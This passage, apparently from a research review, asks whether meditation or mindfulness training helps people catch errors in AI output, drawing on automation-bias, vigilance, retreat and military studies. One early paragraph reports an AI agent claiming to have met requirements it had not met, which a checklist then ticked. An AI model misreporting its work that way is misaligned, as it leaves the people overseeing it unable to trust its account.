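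People who accepted wrong answers were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The effect was large (g = 0.85) but again very uncertain, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interface's checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green tick wherever the agent had reported meeting a requirement, even if the agent had not met it. People could therefore check every item and still rely entirely on the agent's account.

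### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied misplaced trust long before language models, mostly with autopilots, alarms and other automated aids. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and automation bias when an aid gives advice. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

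Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 more recent studies, with 19,774 participants in total, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They note that researchers still disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and they use the two terms interchangeably.

The difference between complacency and automation bias matters for attention training. Suppose the AI system has entered 421 where the report has 412. A complacent analyst doesn't open the report, while an analyst with automation bias may open it, read 412 and keep 421 anyway. Attention training might help the complacent analyst if they drifted into skipping checks rather than chose to. It is less likely to help someone who has seen the right number and discounted it.

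According to earlier work that Romeo and Conti cite, people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify or when it is usually right. Romeo and Conti also conclude that explanations can make users more willing to accept an AI system but often don't make their decisions more accurate. The Microsoft results are consistent with these findings.

#### Following good and bad advice

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people distinguish good advice from bad. The 295 participants saw 80 faces, half of them photographs and half computer-generated, and judged which were real. They also saw a prediction about each face, and believed it came from either an AI system or other people. Half of the predictions were wrong.

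Participants followed 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as the 67% people achieved without advice in an earlier study, so the correct predictions seem to have helped about as much as the wrong ones hurt. Participants followed predictions attributed to an AI about as often as those attributed to humans (48 and 47 times out of 80). This suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is a general tendency to take advice.

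The negative criterion that Pearson and colleagues report shows a readiness to follow advice, whether or not the face was real. They counted a hit when someone answered correctly after correct advice, and a false alarm when someone answered wrongly after wrong advice. The person had followed the advice in both cases, so the scoring does not support their interpretation that people tended to call faces real.

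If we treat each rejected prediction in these data as a flag, participants flagged 57% of the wrong predictions (their hit rate) and 24% of the correct ones (their false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.87 and a c of about 0.26. They were much worse at spotting errors than the analyst with the spreadsheet, whose d′ was 1.81, and like the analyst they leaned towards accepting what they reviewed.

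People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at this, but only when they thought the advice came from AI. Beck and colleagues found something similar among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey about AI a week before checking the emissions figures. Those sceptical of AI wrongly rejected more correct figures, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Neither study shows that making people more sceptical would make them better reviewers, because sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

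#### How long suspicion lasts

Catching an obvious AI mistake may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, participants fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the finding is at most suggestive.

Beck and colleagues tested whether first impressions matter by making the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong. This made no difference to how people judged the other seven. However, those participants had to spot the early errors themselves, whereas the programmers knew something was wrong when a check failed.

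### Sensible shortcuts

People miss some errors because they choose to spend their time on other work. If the analyst takes one minute to check each figure, checking all 500 takes 500 minutes and catches 14 errors, or about one every 36 minutes. If the AI system improved until only 2 of the 500 figures were wrong, the same hit rate would mean about six hours of checking for each error caught. An analyst with other work to do might reasonably check only the most important figures and miss errors in the rest.

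Before running their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use AI regularly. Several said they checked its output less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or after the system had done well for a while. One called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness, because they knew at the time that they were not checking properly. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who discovered that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist. Meditation might help people who don't notice that they have stopped checking, but it would not give those who stop deliberately a new reason to continue.

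Professional developers make similar compromises. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used AI agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent produced anything, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the results. They found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That is risky, because all the hidden defects in the programming study passed the automatic checks. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

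A little extra work also affects what people flag. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy barely changed. In signal detection terms, the extra typing raised their criterion but barely changed their sensitivity. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying.

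Reviewing can be demanding even with an AI system's help. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased the workload of people trying to understand computer code, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience. The paper's explanation is that people still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's account with their own. This extra work gives people another reason to take shortcuts.

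### How AI review differs from watching a clock

These tasks have little in common with the ones that psychologists use to study vigilance:

| Task | Length | Time per item | Share with an error or signal | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 2 hours | 1 second | Under 1% | Almost none |
| Network readings (Gyles and colleagues) | 12 minutes | 1.5 seconds | 20% | Almost none |
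| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 10 tables, about 9 minutes | About 55 seconds | 57% of the scored figures | Reporting rules |
| Faces with advice (Pearson and colleagues) | 80 faces | Chosen by the participant | 50% of the advice | Little |
| Web research, final study (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 8 answers | About 4 minutes | 50% | General knowledge |
| Code with hidden defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 6 tasks | 6 to 11 minutes for hidden defects | 33% hidden, 33% visible | Python |

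For attention training, the most important difference between Mackworth's clock test and reviewing AI output may be the time available for each item. A watcher whose mind wandered for two seconds during the clock test could miss a signal and have no second chance to see it. If a reviewer's mind wanders for two seconds while checking an emissions table, the table is still on the screen, so the lapse causes a short delay but not necessarily a missed error. Lapses are more likely to cause missed errors when people click through items quickly, or when they reach the end of a page without realising that they haven't taken it in.

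The signals also differ in how easy they are to recognise. Anyone watching the pointer could easily recognise its double jump, but someone might study code for ten minutes without noticing that a calculation omits a refund. A lapse of attention probably explains a missed double jump, whereas a reviewer could miss the omitted refund for several reasons. Training that improves scores on a laboratory test of sustained attention would therefore probably improve AI review by less.

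The AI studies may also understate the role of attention in ordinary work. Errors were very common in all of them, and people usually detect a larger share of errors when errors are common. The sessions were short, and participants knew someone was assessing them. An analyst on the fourth spreadsheet of the day, with 4% of the figures wrong and nobody watching, probably lapses more often than someone checking ten tables for a study. The estimate that lapses caused at most 18 percentage points of the misses applies to those ten tables, so it could be too low for a full day of review.

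### Does detection fall during a long review?

No published study appears to track how many errors people catch over the course of a session reviewing a language model's output. The idea that reviewers of AI output tire and miss more errors therefore rests mostly on older vigilance research and on argument. For example, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in the *JAMA* commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against depending on doctors' watchfulness to keep medical AI safe.

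Beck and colleagues could not check whether accuracy changed during the task, because their software did not record the order of the last seven tables. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of these, compared with 71 seconds on each of the first three. But the first three tables were the same for everyone and may have taken longer to read, and people may also have become more efficient. The researchers add that the task may have been too short to show fatigue.

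Researchers have seen similar changes in people paid to check claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that online workers who judged whether statements were true spent much less time on the last statements than on the first, and tended to make fewer searches as they went on. It suggests fatigue, boredom and learning as reasons. The statements did not come from AI, and a worker who has learned where to look may need fewer searches to reach the right answer.

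Fatigue seems to build up when people work with AI. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete three Python tasks and found that stress and fatigue increased from one task to the next. Checking the AI's code partly explained the increase. But tired people do not always miss more errors, and participants worked faster and more accurately with AI than without it.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) is the only large study to cover a period of months. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. Reviewers approved 31% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 37% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last.

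This could happen if reviewers had started approving code without checking it carefully, but Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the approved code contained errors. The agents may have improved between January and July 2025, when the reviews took place, and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. The reviewers' written comments became no less varied or specific, which is some evidence that they were still reading the code. To tell whether the code got better or the reviewing got worse, researchers would need to plant known errors at different times and count how many the reviewers caught.

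## Intensive meditation and sustained attention

If attention training reduces lapses, the largest reductions should appear in people who train the most. People on a meditation retreat may practise for five to ten hours a day, far more than an employer could ask of a reviewer. If retreats did not improve sustained attention, ten minutes a day with an app would be unlikely to.

### How watching the breath could help with checking

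Lutz, Slagter and colleagues, in *Attention regulation and monitoring in meditation*, divide focused-attention meditation into four skills: concentrating on the breath, noticing that attention has drifted, letting go of the distraction, and returning to the breath. Beginners use all four many times in one sitting. With long practice, attention is supposed to stay on the breath more easily, so meditators need the last three skills less often.

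Someone watching Mackworth's clock and the analyst with the spreadsheet both need all of these skills. Noticing a lapse helps the analyst more, because they can go back to the last row they remember.

Unlike either task, watching the breath involves no right or wrong answers. A meditator gets no practice in comparing two numbers, deciding whether a difference matters, or flagging it. Meditation could even lead people to miss some errors. Lutz and colleagues think a narrow focus might make people less likely to notice things outside it, so an analyst absorbed in matching digits might overlook a wrong heading above the column.

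They also cite an early study in which open-monitoring meditators outperformed focused-attention meditators when a stimulus was unexpected, but not when it was expected. Reviewers rarely know what the next error will look like, so open monitoring may suit them better. But the study compared people who already practised one style or the other, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

### The three-month retreat

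The strongest evidence comes from the Shamatha Project, named after a Buddhist form of focused-attention meditation. Zanesco, King and colleagues describe its design in *Cognitive Aging and Long-Term Maintenance of Attentional Improvements Following Meditation Training* (2018). The researchers recruited 60 experienced meditators aged 22 to 69 and randomly assigned them to two groups, matched for age, gender, personality and meditation experience. Thirty lived at a retreat centre in Colorado for three months and trained with the Buddhist teacher B. Alan Wallace. The other 30 went on a waiting list and lived as usual, except that they travelled to the centre for a week of tests at the beginning, middle and end of the retreat. About three months later, 29 of them did an identical retreat.

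Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported the first attention results in *Intensive Meditation Training Improves Perceptual Discrimination and Sustained Attention* (2010). Participants meditated for about five hours a day. In the test, a single line flashed on a screen every two seconds for 32 minutes. Nine in ten lines were the same length, and participants had to respond to the shorter ones.

Before the main test, the researchers spent about ten minutes adjusting the length of the short line for each participant, until that person judged 75% of lines correctly (85% at the first test). The resulting length is the person's *threshold*, and a threshold closer to the length of the long line means the person can see finer differences. Without this step, the test would have been easier for people with sharper eyesight.

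After training, the first retreat group could see finer differences than the waiting-list group. *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, which tested a much shorter course, reports an η² of 0.09 for this difference, so group assignment accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in scores.

During the first retreat, the researchers reset the line's length to each person's current threshold before every test, so anyone who had learned to see finer differences got a harder test. This made other improvements hard to see. During the second retreat, they kept each person's line at its starting length. Sensitivity then rose, and it declined less over the 32 minutes.

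MacLean and colleagues suggest that participants found it easier to stay attentive because they could see the short lines better. If so, the result is less useful to the analyst, because hard-to-see digits are rarely the reason for missing a figure from the wrong year. It might be more useful to someone inspecting X-rays.

The second retreat also had no comparison group, because everyone on the waiting list was now in training. These participants had already taken the test three times during the first retreat, so they had probably gained most of what they could from repeating it. But the researchers could not measure how much the participants would have improved without meditating.

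### Resisting a habitual response

Participants also took a version of the test with the rule reversed, clicking for every long line and holding back for the rare short one. Clicking soon becomes a habit, much as approving does for a reviewer who has just passed 200 correct figures. *Enhanced response inhibition during intensive meditation training predicts improvements* (2011) reports that the first retreat group got better at this test while the waiting-list group did not, and that the waiting-list group then improved during its own retreat.

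The table shows the average scores that Zanesco and colleagues report, including those from three later follow-ups. The accuracy score, A, is related to A′ and ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Variability is the standard deviation of a person's reaction times divided by the average of those times. Reaction times vary more when attention fluctuates, so researchers treat variability as an indirect measure of lapses.

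| | Before | Middle | End | 6 months | 1.5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retreat: accuracy | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | not tested | 0.90 |
| First retreat: variability | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | not tested | 0.26 |
| Second retreat: accuracy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Second retreat: variability | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The rise from 0.80 to 0.88 in the first retreat depends on an adjustment. The first test was easier than the later ones because the researchers had set the line for 85% correct answers instead of 75%, so they multiplied the first score by 75/85 to make it comparable. Without this adjustment, it would be about 0.91, higher than any later score in that group. The true gain is therefore very uncertain.

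The comparison with the waiting-list group is more trustworthy, because that group went through the same change in difficulty. But when its members arrived for their own retreat, before any training, they also scored 0.88 on a line set for 75% correct answers. A score of 0.88 is therefore not in itself a sign of success. The matching scores do not mean that the first group's training failed, because resetting the line tends to even out scores.

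The second retreat is easier to interpret because the line stayed the same length throughout. Accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.92. If participants wrongly held back on 5% of the long lines both times, they would have caught 64% of the short lines before the retreat and 78% after it. Accuracy also declined about half as much over the 32 minutes. These improvements are large, but this retreat also had no untrained comparison group.

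### Seven years later

Accuracy held up well after the retreats. Zanesco and colleagues confirmed that it changed by less than half of the original gain for at least four years after the first retreat and for two years after the second, though the original gain from the first retreat is doubtful. The results for later years were inconclusive when they analysed each retreat separately.

The improvement in variability did not last. In the second group, variability fell from 0.26 to 0.20 during the retreat but was back at 0.25 six months later. This is the more worrying result for reviewers, because variability is more closely related to lapses than the other measure is. The change of setting may explain part of the reversal, since people took the test during the retreats in dark, quiet rooms in the building where they lived and meditated, and afterwards at home on a laptop. That would still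 be a concern for reviewers, because an office is more like a home than a retreat centre.

All forty participants who estimated how much they had practised over the seven years had continued meditating. Their median was about 1,900 hours outside retreats, or roughly 45 minutes a day, and 85% had attended at least one more retreat. Even so, the groups mostly kept or lost their earlier gains and did not improve further. Zanesco and colleagues find this "sobering" for anyone who hopes that short or less intensive courses will produce lasting gains. They think periods of intensive training may be necessary.

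Zanesco and colleagues found a link between continued practice and performance. Among 19 people from the second retreat, older participants who had meditated more kept more of their accuracy and had steadier reaction times. However, participants chose how much to meditate, and people whose minds stayed sharp may have found it easier to continue. The researchers accept that they cannot infer cause and effect. They also could not measure how quickly the gains fade after someone stops meditating, because nobody in the sample had stopped completely.

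### Tones and nonsense

In *Mental Training Enhances Attentional Stability* (2009), Antoine Lutz and colleagues played tones in both of the participants' ears and asked them to attend to one ear and respond to occasional odd tones there. After three months of intensive meditation, participants' reaction times varied less, as did the timing of their brain waves in response to the tones. Reaction times steadied most in the people whose brain responses became most consistent.

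These results fit the idea that meditation reduces lapses, but as Zanesco and colleagues point out, Lutz's team reported no improvement in accuracy. The participants were also interested in meditation, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's news release *Study* (2009). Hill, Van Dam and colleagues (2020) later looked for similar brain responses in experienced meditators and found no difference from non-meditators. They compared existing groups rather than testing people before and after a retreat, so a retreat might still have a temporary effect.

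Unlike the second Shamatha retreat, the one-month retreat mentioned in the section on vigilance had a comparison group that took the tests over the same period. Zanesco and colleagues tested people who had signed up for the retreat, which was in California, and people with similar experience from the same centre's meditation classes. The final analysis covered 26 people from the retreat and 24 from the classes.

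| | Accuracy (A′), before | Accuracy (A′), after | Variability, before | Variability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.306 | 0.234 |
| Comparison group | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.326 | 0.299 |

The comparison group gained almost two-thirds as much accuracy as the retreat group just by taking the test again. The remaining difference in accuracy might partly reflect a change in criterion, which affects A′. The fall in variability is more convincing, because it does not depend on A′ and was well over twice as large in the retreat group.

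Both groups also improved equally at seeing small differences in length, so better eyesight cannot explain the retreat group's advantage here. That makes this result more relevant to reviewers than MacLean's. The retreat group's performance also seemed to decline less during the session, but the evidence was weak because a statistical model that included this effect fitted the data no better than one without it.

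Zanesco and King (2016) used the task that most resembles checking AI output. People from the three-month and one-month retreats read a text and watched for passages that did not make sense. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the text in the first study was a children's story. In both studies, people's minds wandered less after the retreat, and they did less "mindless reading", in which the eyes keep moving but the reader takes nothing in. The one-month study included a comparison group with similar meditation experience, while the three-month study compared 30 people with their own earlier scores.

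This is the most encouraging retreat result for reviewers, because people who had practised watching the breath got better at noticing faults in a text. But the faults were gibberish, which any attentive reader can recognise and current AI systems seldom write. Their errors are more often plausible numbers and fluent sentences that are false, and spotting these often takes knowledge as well as attention.

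### Was it the meditation?

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the first Shamatha group was more able from the start, but it does not separate the effects of meditation from those of spending three months in the mountains, away from work and daily chores. In the one-month study, Zanesco and colleagues acknowledge that natural surroundings might have restored people's attention. They add that people on the retreat practised self-control all day by eating and walking slowly and not talking, which might have helped them hold back a click.

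The obvious remedy is to give the comparison group a retreat too. In *Enhanced Attentional Network by Short-Term Intensive Meditation*, Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared 23 people on a four-day meditation retreat with 14 on a relaxation retreat. But they studied how people become alert, direct their attention and deal with conflicting information, rather than how well they keep watch for half an hour. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison over three months.

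Motivation is another possible explanation, because a waiting list does not control for it. The Shamatha Project's waiting-list members were equally committed to meditation, but they knew they had not yet had the training.

Zanesco and colleagues addressed this in the one-month study by asking participants about their motivation and effort right after each test. Neither changed more in the retreat group, and neither consistently predicted performance. This is a reasonable reply, but people may misjudge their own effort, and the motivation questionnaire was only marginally reliable. No earlier study of an intensive retreat had measured motivation, so the reply does not cover the three-month project.

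On the same questionnaires, people reported feeling more focused after the retreat. Those whose concentration seemed to have improved most also had the largest falls in variability, but their accuracy did not improve more than other people's. A reviewer who reports better concentration after a retreat may therefore not be catching any more errors.

Almost all of these participants had meditated before, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. They may already have had some of the benefits, leaving less room for improvement. But people who volunteer for months of silence and practice probably find meditation easier or more rewarding than most, so reviewers who try it at a manager's suggestion might benefit much less.

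### What the dose would mean for a reviewer

Meditating five hours a day for three months adds up to about 450 hours. Zanesco and colleagues put the solitary practice at about six hours a day, which would total 540 hours, not counting group sessions. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in three months. The one-month retreat was more intense, with thirteen 45-minute sessions a day, or about 270 hours in four weeks.

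A reviewer who meditated for half an hour every day would need two and a half to three years to match the total meditation time in the Shamatha project. Nobody knows whether practice spread out this way has the same effect, and there is some reason to doubt it, because 45 minutes a day did not preserve the steadier reaction times in the follow-up. According to UC Davis, Clifford Saron, who worked on the project, has acknowledged that few people have three months to spare and that the minimum effective amount is unknown.

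A shorter retreat might provide much of the benefit. In the second Shamatha retreat, about three-quarters of the gain in accuracy had appeared by the halfway point. But by then participants had meditated for at least 225 hours, more than ten times the class time of an eight-week mindfulness course.

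## Short mindfulness courses and sustained attention

Few employers would send reviewers on a retreat, but many could offer an eight-week course or a few hours of classes spread over a month. The fairest test of an eight-week course is *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, a 2014 paper by Donal MacCoon and colleagues. They randomly assigned 63 people who had never meditated to mindfulness-based stress reduction or a health programme, and gave both groups the line test from the first Shamatha retreat.

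### A mindfulness course against a health course

The health programme was an unusually good active control. Participants learned about nutrition, exercised, worked on their posture and balance, and relaxed to music. Both groups spent the same number of hours in class, including one full day, and had 45 minutes of homework six days a week. Classes took about 28 hours, and participants reported about 31 hours of homework on average. The total of about 59 hours, which included some yoga and discussion, was about an eighth of the meditation time in the three-month retreat.

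MacCoon and colleagues also gave everyone the first test before assigning them to groups. In the retreat study, participants already knew their group when they took the first test, and people who have just learned they are going on a waiting list may not try as hard.

Participants took a 24-minute test in which they watched for rare short lines. They took it before the course, just after it, and about four months later. The analysis covered 29 people from the mindfulness course and 25 from the health programme. Average accuracy (A′) went from 0.91 to 0.90 in the mindfulness group and stayed at 0.91 in the health group. Four months later, it was 0.91 in the mindfulness group and 0.90 in the health group. People who had done more homework did not improve more.

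After the course, accuracy fell less steeply during the test in the mindfulness group than in the health group, but the mindfulness group also started the test with lower accuracy, so it had less room to decline. An analyst who misses more errors than a colleague in the first half-hour, and no fewer later on, would also show a shallower decline but catch fewer errors overall. MacCoon and colleagues tried other ways of modelling the decline and concluded that the result did not support their hypothesis.

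The course may have helped people see finer differences in length. On the researchers' scale, the mindfulness group improved by 3.3 points during the course and the health group by 1.4. The difference between the groups was clear under one statistical method but not under another. By the four-month test, the health group had gained 3.8 points in total and the mindfulness group 3.0, so any advantage was probably temporary.

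MacCoon and colleagues make too strong a claim when they conclude both that the course does not affect sensitivity and that their study was large enough to show this. Their power calculation was for an effect of 1.73 standard deviations, far more than anyone should expect from a course. A simple comparison of 29 people with 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, and will miss a difference of 0.5 more often than not.

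MacCoon's team also reset the line to each person's threshold before every test, which may have hidden some improvement, as it may have in the first Shamatha retreat. The two studies ran at the same time, so MacCoon's team could not copy the change MacLean's team made for the second retreat.

The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but could easily have missed a small one. MacCoon and colleagues cite an earlier trial, by Anderson, Lau and colleagues (2007), that compared the same kind of course with a waiting list. It found no difference on a test in which people watched for a target letter. Comparisons with a waiting list usually make a treatment look better than it is, so the lack of a difference is a little more discouraging.

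#### Attention or effort?

In *Mindfulness training affects attention—or is it attentional effort?*, Jensen, Vangkilde and colleagues (2012) showed why the comparison group matters. They randomly assigned 48 young adults to a mindfulness course, a stress-reduction course without mindfulness, or no course. Before the final tests, they offered money for doing better to half of the people who took no course.

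On every measure based on reaction times, the people with a financial incentive improved as much as the mindfulness group or more. A few minutes of trying harder could produce the same gain as eight weeks of classes. But the mindfulness group improved more than all the others on selective attention, and only that group became able to consciously see fainter or briefer images. Both findings need repeating, because most groups had about a dozen people. The results suggest that researchers should be especially wary of reaction times, which people can improve at will.

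### What the standard test measures

Most research on shorter courses uses the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which Ian Robertson and colleagues introduced in 1997. Digits from 0 to 9 appear one at a time for 0.25 seconds each, with 0.9 seconds between them. Participants press the space bar for every digit except 3. The neuroscientist Amishi Jha and colleagues at the University of Miami have done much of this research. Their version of the task has 546 digits, 27 of them threes, and takes 15 to 20 minutes.

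Researchers count how often people press for a 3 by mistake. They also calculate A′ from how often people correctly hold back for a 3 and how often they wrongly hold back for another digit. As in the retreat studies, they measure how much reaction times vary. The test occasionally pauses so that people can rate how focused they were on the task.

The SART resembles review work in two ways. Threes make up 5% of the digits, close to the 4% of wrong figures in the analyst's spreadsheet, and people have to interrupt a routine response, as in the reversed line test from the Shamatha retreats. But anyone can recognise a 3, so the SART cannot measure whether someone would realise that a revenue figure comes from the wrong year.

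A wrong press can also happen when someone is concentrating hard but going too fast to stop in time. William Helton and other psychologists have therefore argued that the SART measures how people trade speed against accuracy, perhaps more than it measures sustained attention. A person who simply decided to slow down would make fewer wrong presses. Researchers can partly test for this by checking whether average reaction times changed.

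SART scores are linked to mind wandering, but only weakly. *Minds "At Attention"* (Jha, Morrison and colleagues, 2015) compared the scores of 134 people with their own ratings of how far their minds had strayed. The correlation was 0.31 for variability and 0.23 for wrong presses, so the ratings accounted for just under 10% of the differences between people in variability and about 5% in wrong presses. The true link may be stronger, because people rate their own attention imprecisely, but a SART score is still a rough guide to how much someone's mind wanders.

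The Miami group has some evidence that such tests matter outside the laboratory. In *Examining cognition in action* (2025), scores on laboratory tests of attentional control predicted how well people performed combat-related tasks in augmented reality. But the study compared different people, and those who are good at one demanding task are often good at others. It does not show that training people on one task would improve their performance on the rest.

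### Eight hours of training before deployment

Jha and colleagues tested whether a short course could protect soldiers' attention in the months before deployment, when training is intense and many are worried about leaving home. Eighty US Army soldiers in Hawaii, who were due to go to Afghanistan, took one of two eight-hour courses spread over eight weeks. Soldiers in one course spent half of the class time practising and discussing mindfulness exercises. Those in the other spent an eighth of it this way and most of the rest in lectures on stress and resilience.

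The researchers compared both groups with Marine reservists preparing for Iraq and with civilians, neither of whom received any training. The table gives their scores after eight weeks, adjusted for differences at the start.

| Group | People analysed | Accuracy (A′) | Threes wrongly pressed | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians, no course | 45 | 0.84 | 53% | 0.44 |
| Soldiers, practice-based course | 33 | 0.82 | 56% | 0.40 |
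| Soldiers, lecture-based course | 37 | 0.77 | 64% | 0.54 |
| Marines, no course | 19 | 0.71 | 71% | 0.47 |

The untrained Marines wrongly pressed for about 19 of the 27 threes, and the soldiers on the practice-based course for about 15. Average reaction times did not differ between the groups, so the soldiers did not make fewer errors by slowing down. If the course caused the difference, it would be a large benefit for eight hours of classes.

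There are good reasons to doubt this result. The researchers recruited the Marines separately, as what they call a sample of convenience, and the Marines did worse than the civilians and the lecture group before the study began. The Marines also belonged to a different service, had a different mission and were heading to a different war. Adjusting for their initial scores does not remove the effects of other things that happened to them over the next eight weeks.

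Comparing the two courses is more informative, because both groups had the same teacher and number of hours, and so perhaps similar expectations. But the researchers assigned soldiers by unit, so artillerymen took the practice-based course and infantrymen took the lecture-based one. The infantrymen started with higher accuracy, so their scores may have fallen partly because unusually good scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Elizabeth Stanley, who created and taught both courses, also co-wrote the paper.

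Soldiers on the practice-based course were assigned 30 minutes of homework a day, or 28 hours over eight weeks, but reported doing about three hours on average. Many must have done almost none. Reviewers whose firm told them to meditate between tasks might well practise as little.

#### Protection and improvement

Accuracy held steady in the practice-based group but fell in the lecture group and among the untrained Marines. It also held steady among the civilians, who took no course.

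If a course only protects attention against months of severe strain, it offers little to an analyst who reviews AI output under an ordinary workload and whose attention is not getting worse. It might still help during a busy reporting season, although the strain of checking spreadsheets late into the evening is quite different from that of preparing for war.

#### Why assignment by unit is a problem

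Armies prefer to train whole units together, which makes scheduling easier but weakens the statistics. Soldiers in the same platoon share commanders, exercises and lost sleep, so their test scores tend to rise and fall together. Forty soldiers from two platoons therefore provide less information than forty soldiers chosen independently. The loss depends on the number of people in each platoon, m, and on the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between platoons, ρ:

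effective number of people = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If differences between platoons account for just 5% of the variation, 40 soldiers in two platoons of 20 provide about as much statistical information as 21 independent soldiers. Analyzing them as 40 independent soldiers will produce significant differences too often.

*Mindfulness training research in military cohorts*, the Miami laboratory's list of its own studies, includes a 2026 paper by Denkova, Tardibuono and colleagues on two cluster-randomised trials in an elite military educational setting. In a cluster-randomised trial, chance decides which groups get the training, rather than researchers or commanders. Such a trial still needs many groups for chance to even out the differences between them. If each course goes to only two platoons, a hard week for one of them can look like an effect of the course. The trial also needs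 an active control.

### Two weeks or four?

*Mindfulness training as cognitive training in high-demand cohorts* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2018), from the Miami group, reported an actual improvement. The participants were 120 men from two US special operations units, who had been selected for their abilities and had served for 11 years on average. The researchers again assigned them by unit. Some took an eight-hour course over two weeks, some took it over four weeks, and the rest took no course. Everyone took the SART before the course and about eight weeks later.

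Participants also completed a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice a signpost or to hear someone speaking to them. Higher scores mean more lapses.

| | Accuracy (A′), before | After | Variability, before | After | Everyday lapses, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.306 | 0.311 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Two-week course | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.278 | 0.294 | 31.7 | 26.5 |
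| Four-week course | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.267 | 0.213 | 31.2 | 26.5 |

The four-week group became clearly more accurate than the others, again without a change in average reaction times. Variability also fell, but the estimated extra drop compared with the untrained group was only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The two-week group's result is harder to explain. The group did the same exercises for the same number of hours, yet its accuracy fell slightly. Perhaps people need time between classes to practise. The two-week course had also ended longer before the second test, so any benefit may have faded. Or the four-week group may have improved for reasons unrelated to mindfulness. The study had three groups, assigned by unit, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

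Many people also missed the second test. The number with usable accuracy scores fell from 34 to 24 in the four-week group and from 43 to 36 in the untrained group. Zanesco and colleagues kept everyone with at least one score in the analysis, which is better than dropping them. But if the men who lost interest in the course would also have done badly on the test, part of the four-week group's apparent gain is due to their absence.

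People's own reports of their attention can be misleading. On the questionnaire, men on both the two-week and four-week courses reported fewer everyday lapses afterwards, but the two-week group did no better on the SART. They may have become more attentive in daily life in a way the SART didn't detect. It seems at least as likely that eight hours of classes about attention had led them to expect fewer lapses, or to judge themselves more kindly.

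### Results from other military studies

Some of the other studies are favourable. *Comparing Mindfulness and Positivity Trainings in High-Demand Cohorts* (Jha, Zanesco and Denkova, 2020) compared mindfulness with a course in positive thinking, and is one of the few military studies with an active control. Performance on tests of working memory and sustained attention declined in both groups, but less in the mindfulness group. Neither course changed how positive or negative people generally felt, so better mood is unlikely to explain the difference. One of the paper's co-authors had developed the mindfulness course and held its copyright.

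Mindfulness teachers may not need years of experience. *Bolstering Cognitive Resilience via Train-the-Trainer Delivery of Mindfulness Training* describes how army performance coaches with no background in mindfulness took a short practical course and then taught soldiers for four weeks. According to *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings*, performance on the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) remained more stable among soldiers who had this kind of training. A firm could more easily have its own staff teach such a course than hire meditation teachers.

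A Norwegian study in the same review was less encouraging. Members of military helicopter units who had mindfulness training found the SART less demanding than those without it, but they were no more accurate and responded more slowly. Reducing reviewers' strain has some value, but it doesn't by itself help them catch errors, and slower work would mean fewer items checked.

Very short training seems to do little. *Mindfulness Training in Military Settings*, a 2025 review by Jha, Izaguirre and Adler, mentions a Dutch study in which 5 to 10 minutes of mindfulness training over 10 days did not change performance on objective tests. The review is much more positive overall and states that mindfulness training enhances and protects attention and working memory. But a large part of the evidence comes from Jha's laboratory, which designed one of the main courses. The Norwegian and Dutch results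 came from elsewhere.

### The decline during the test

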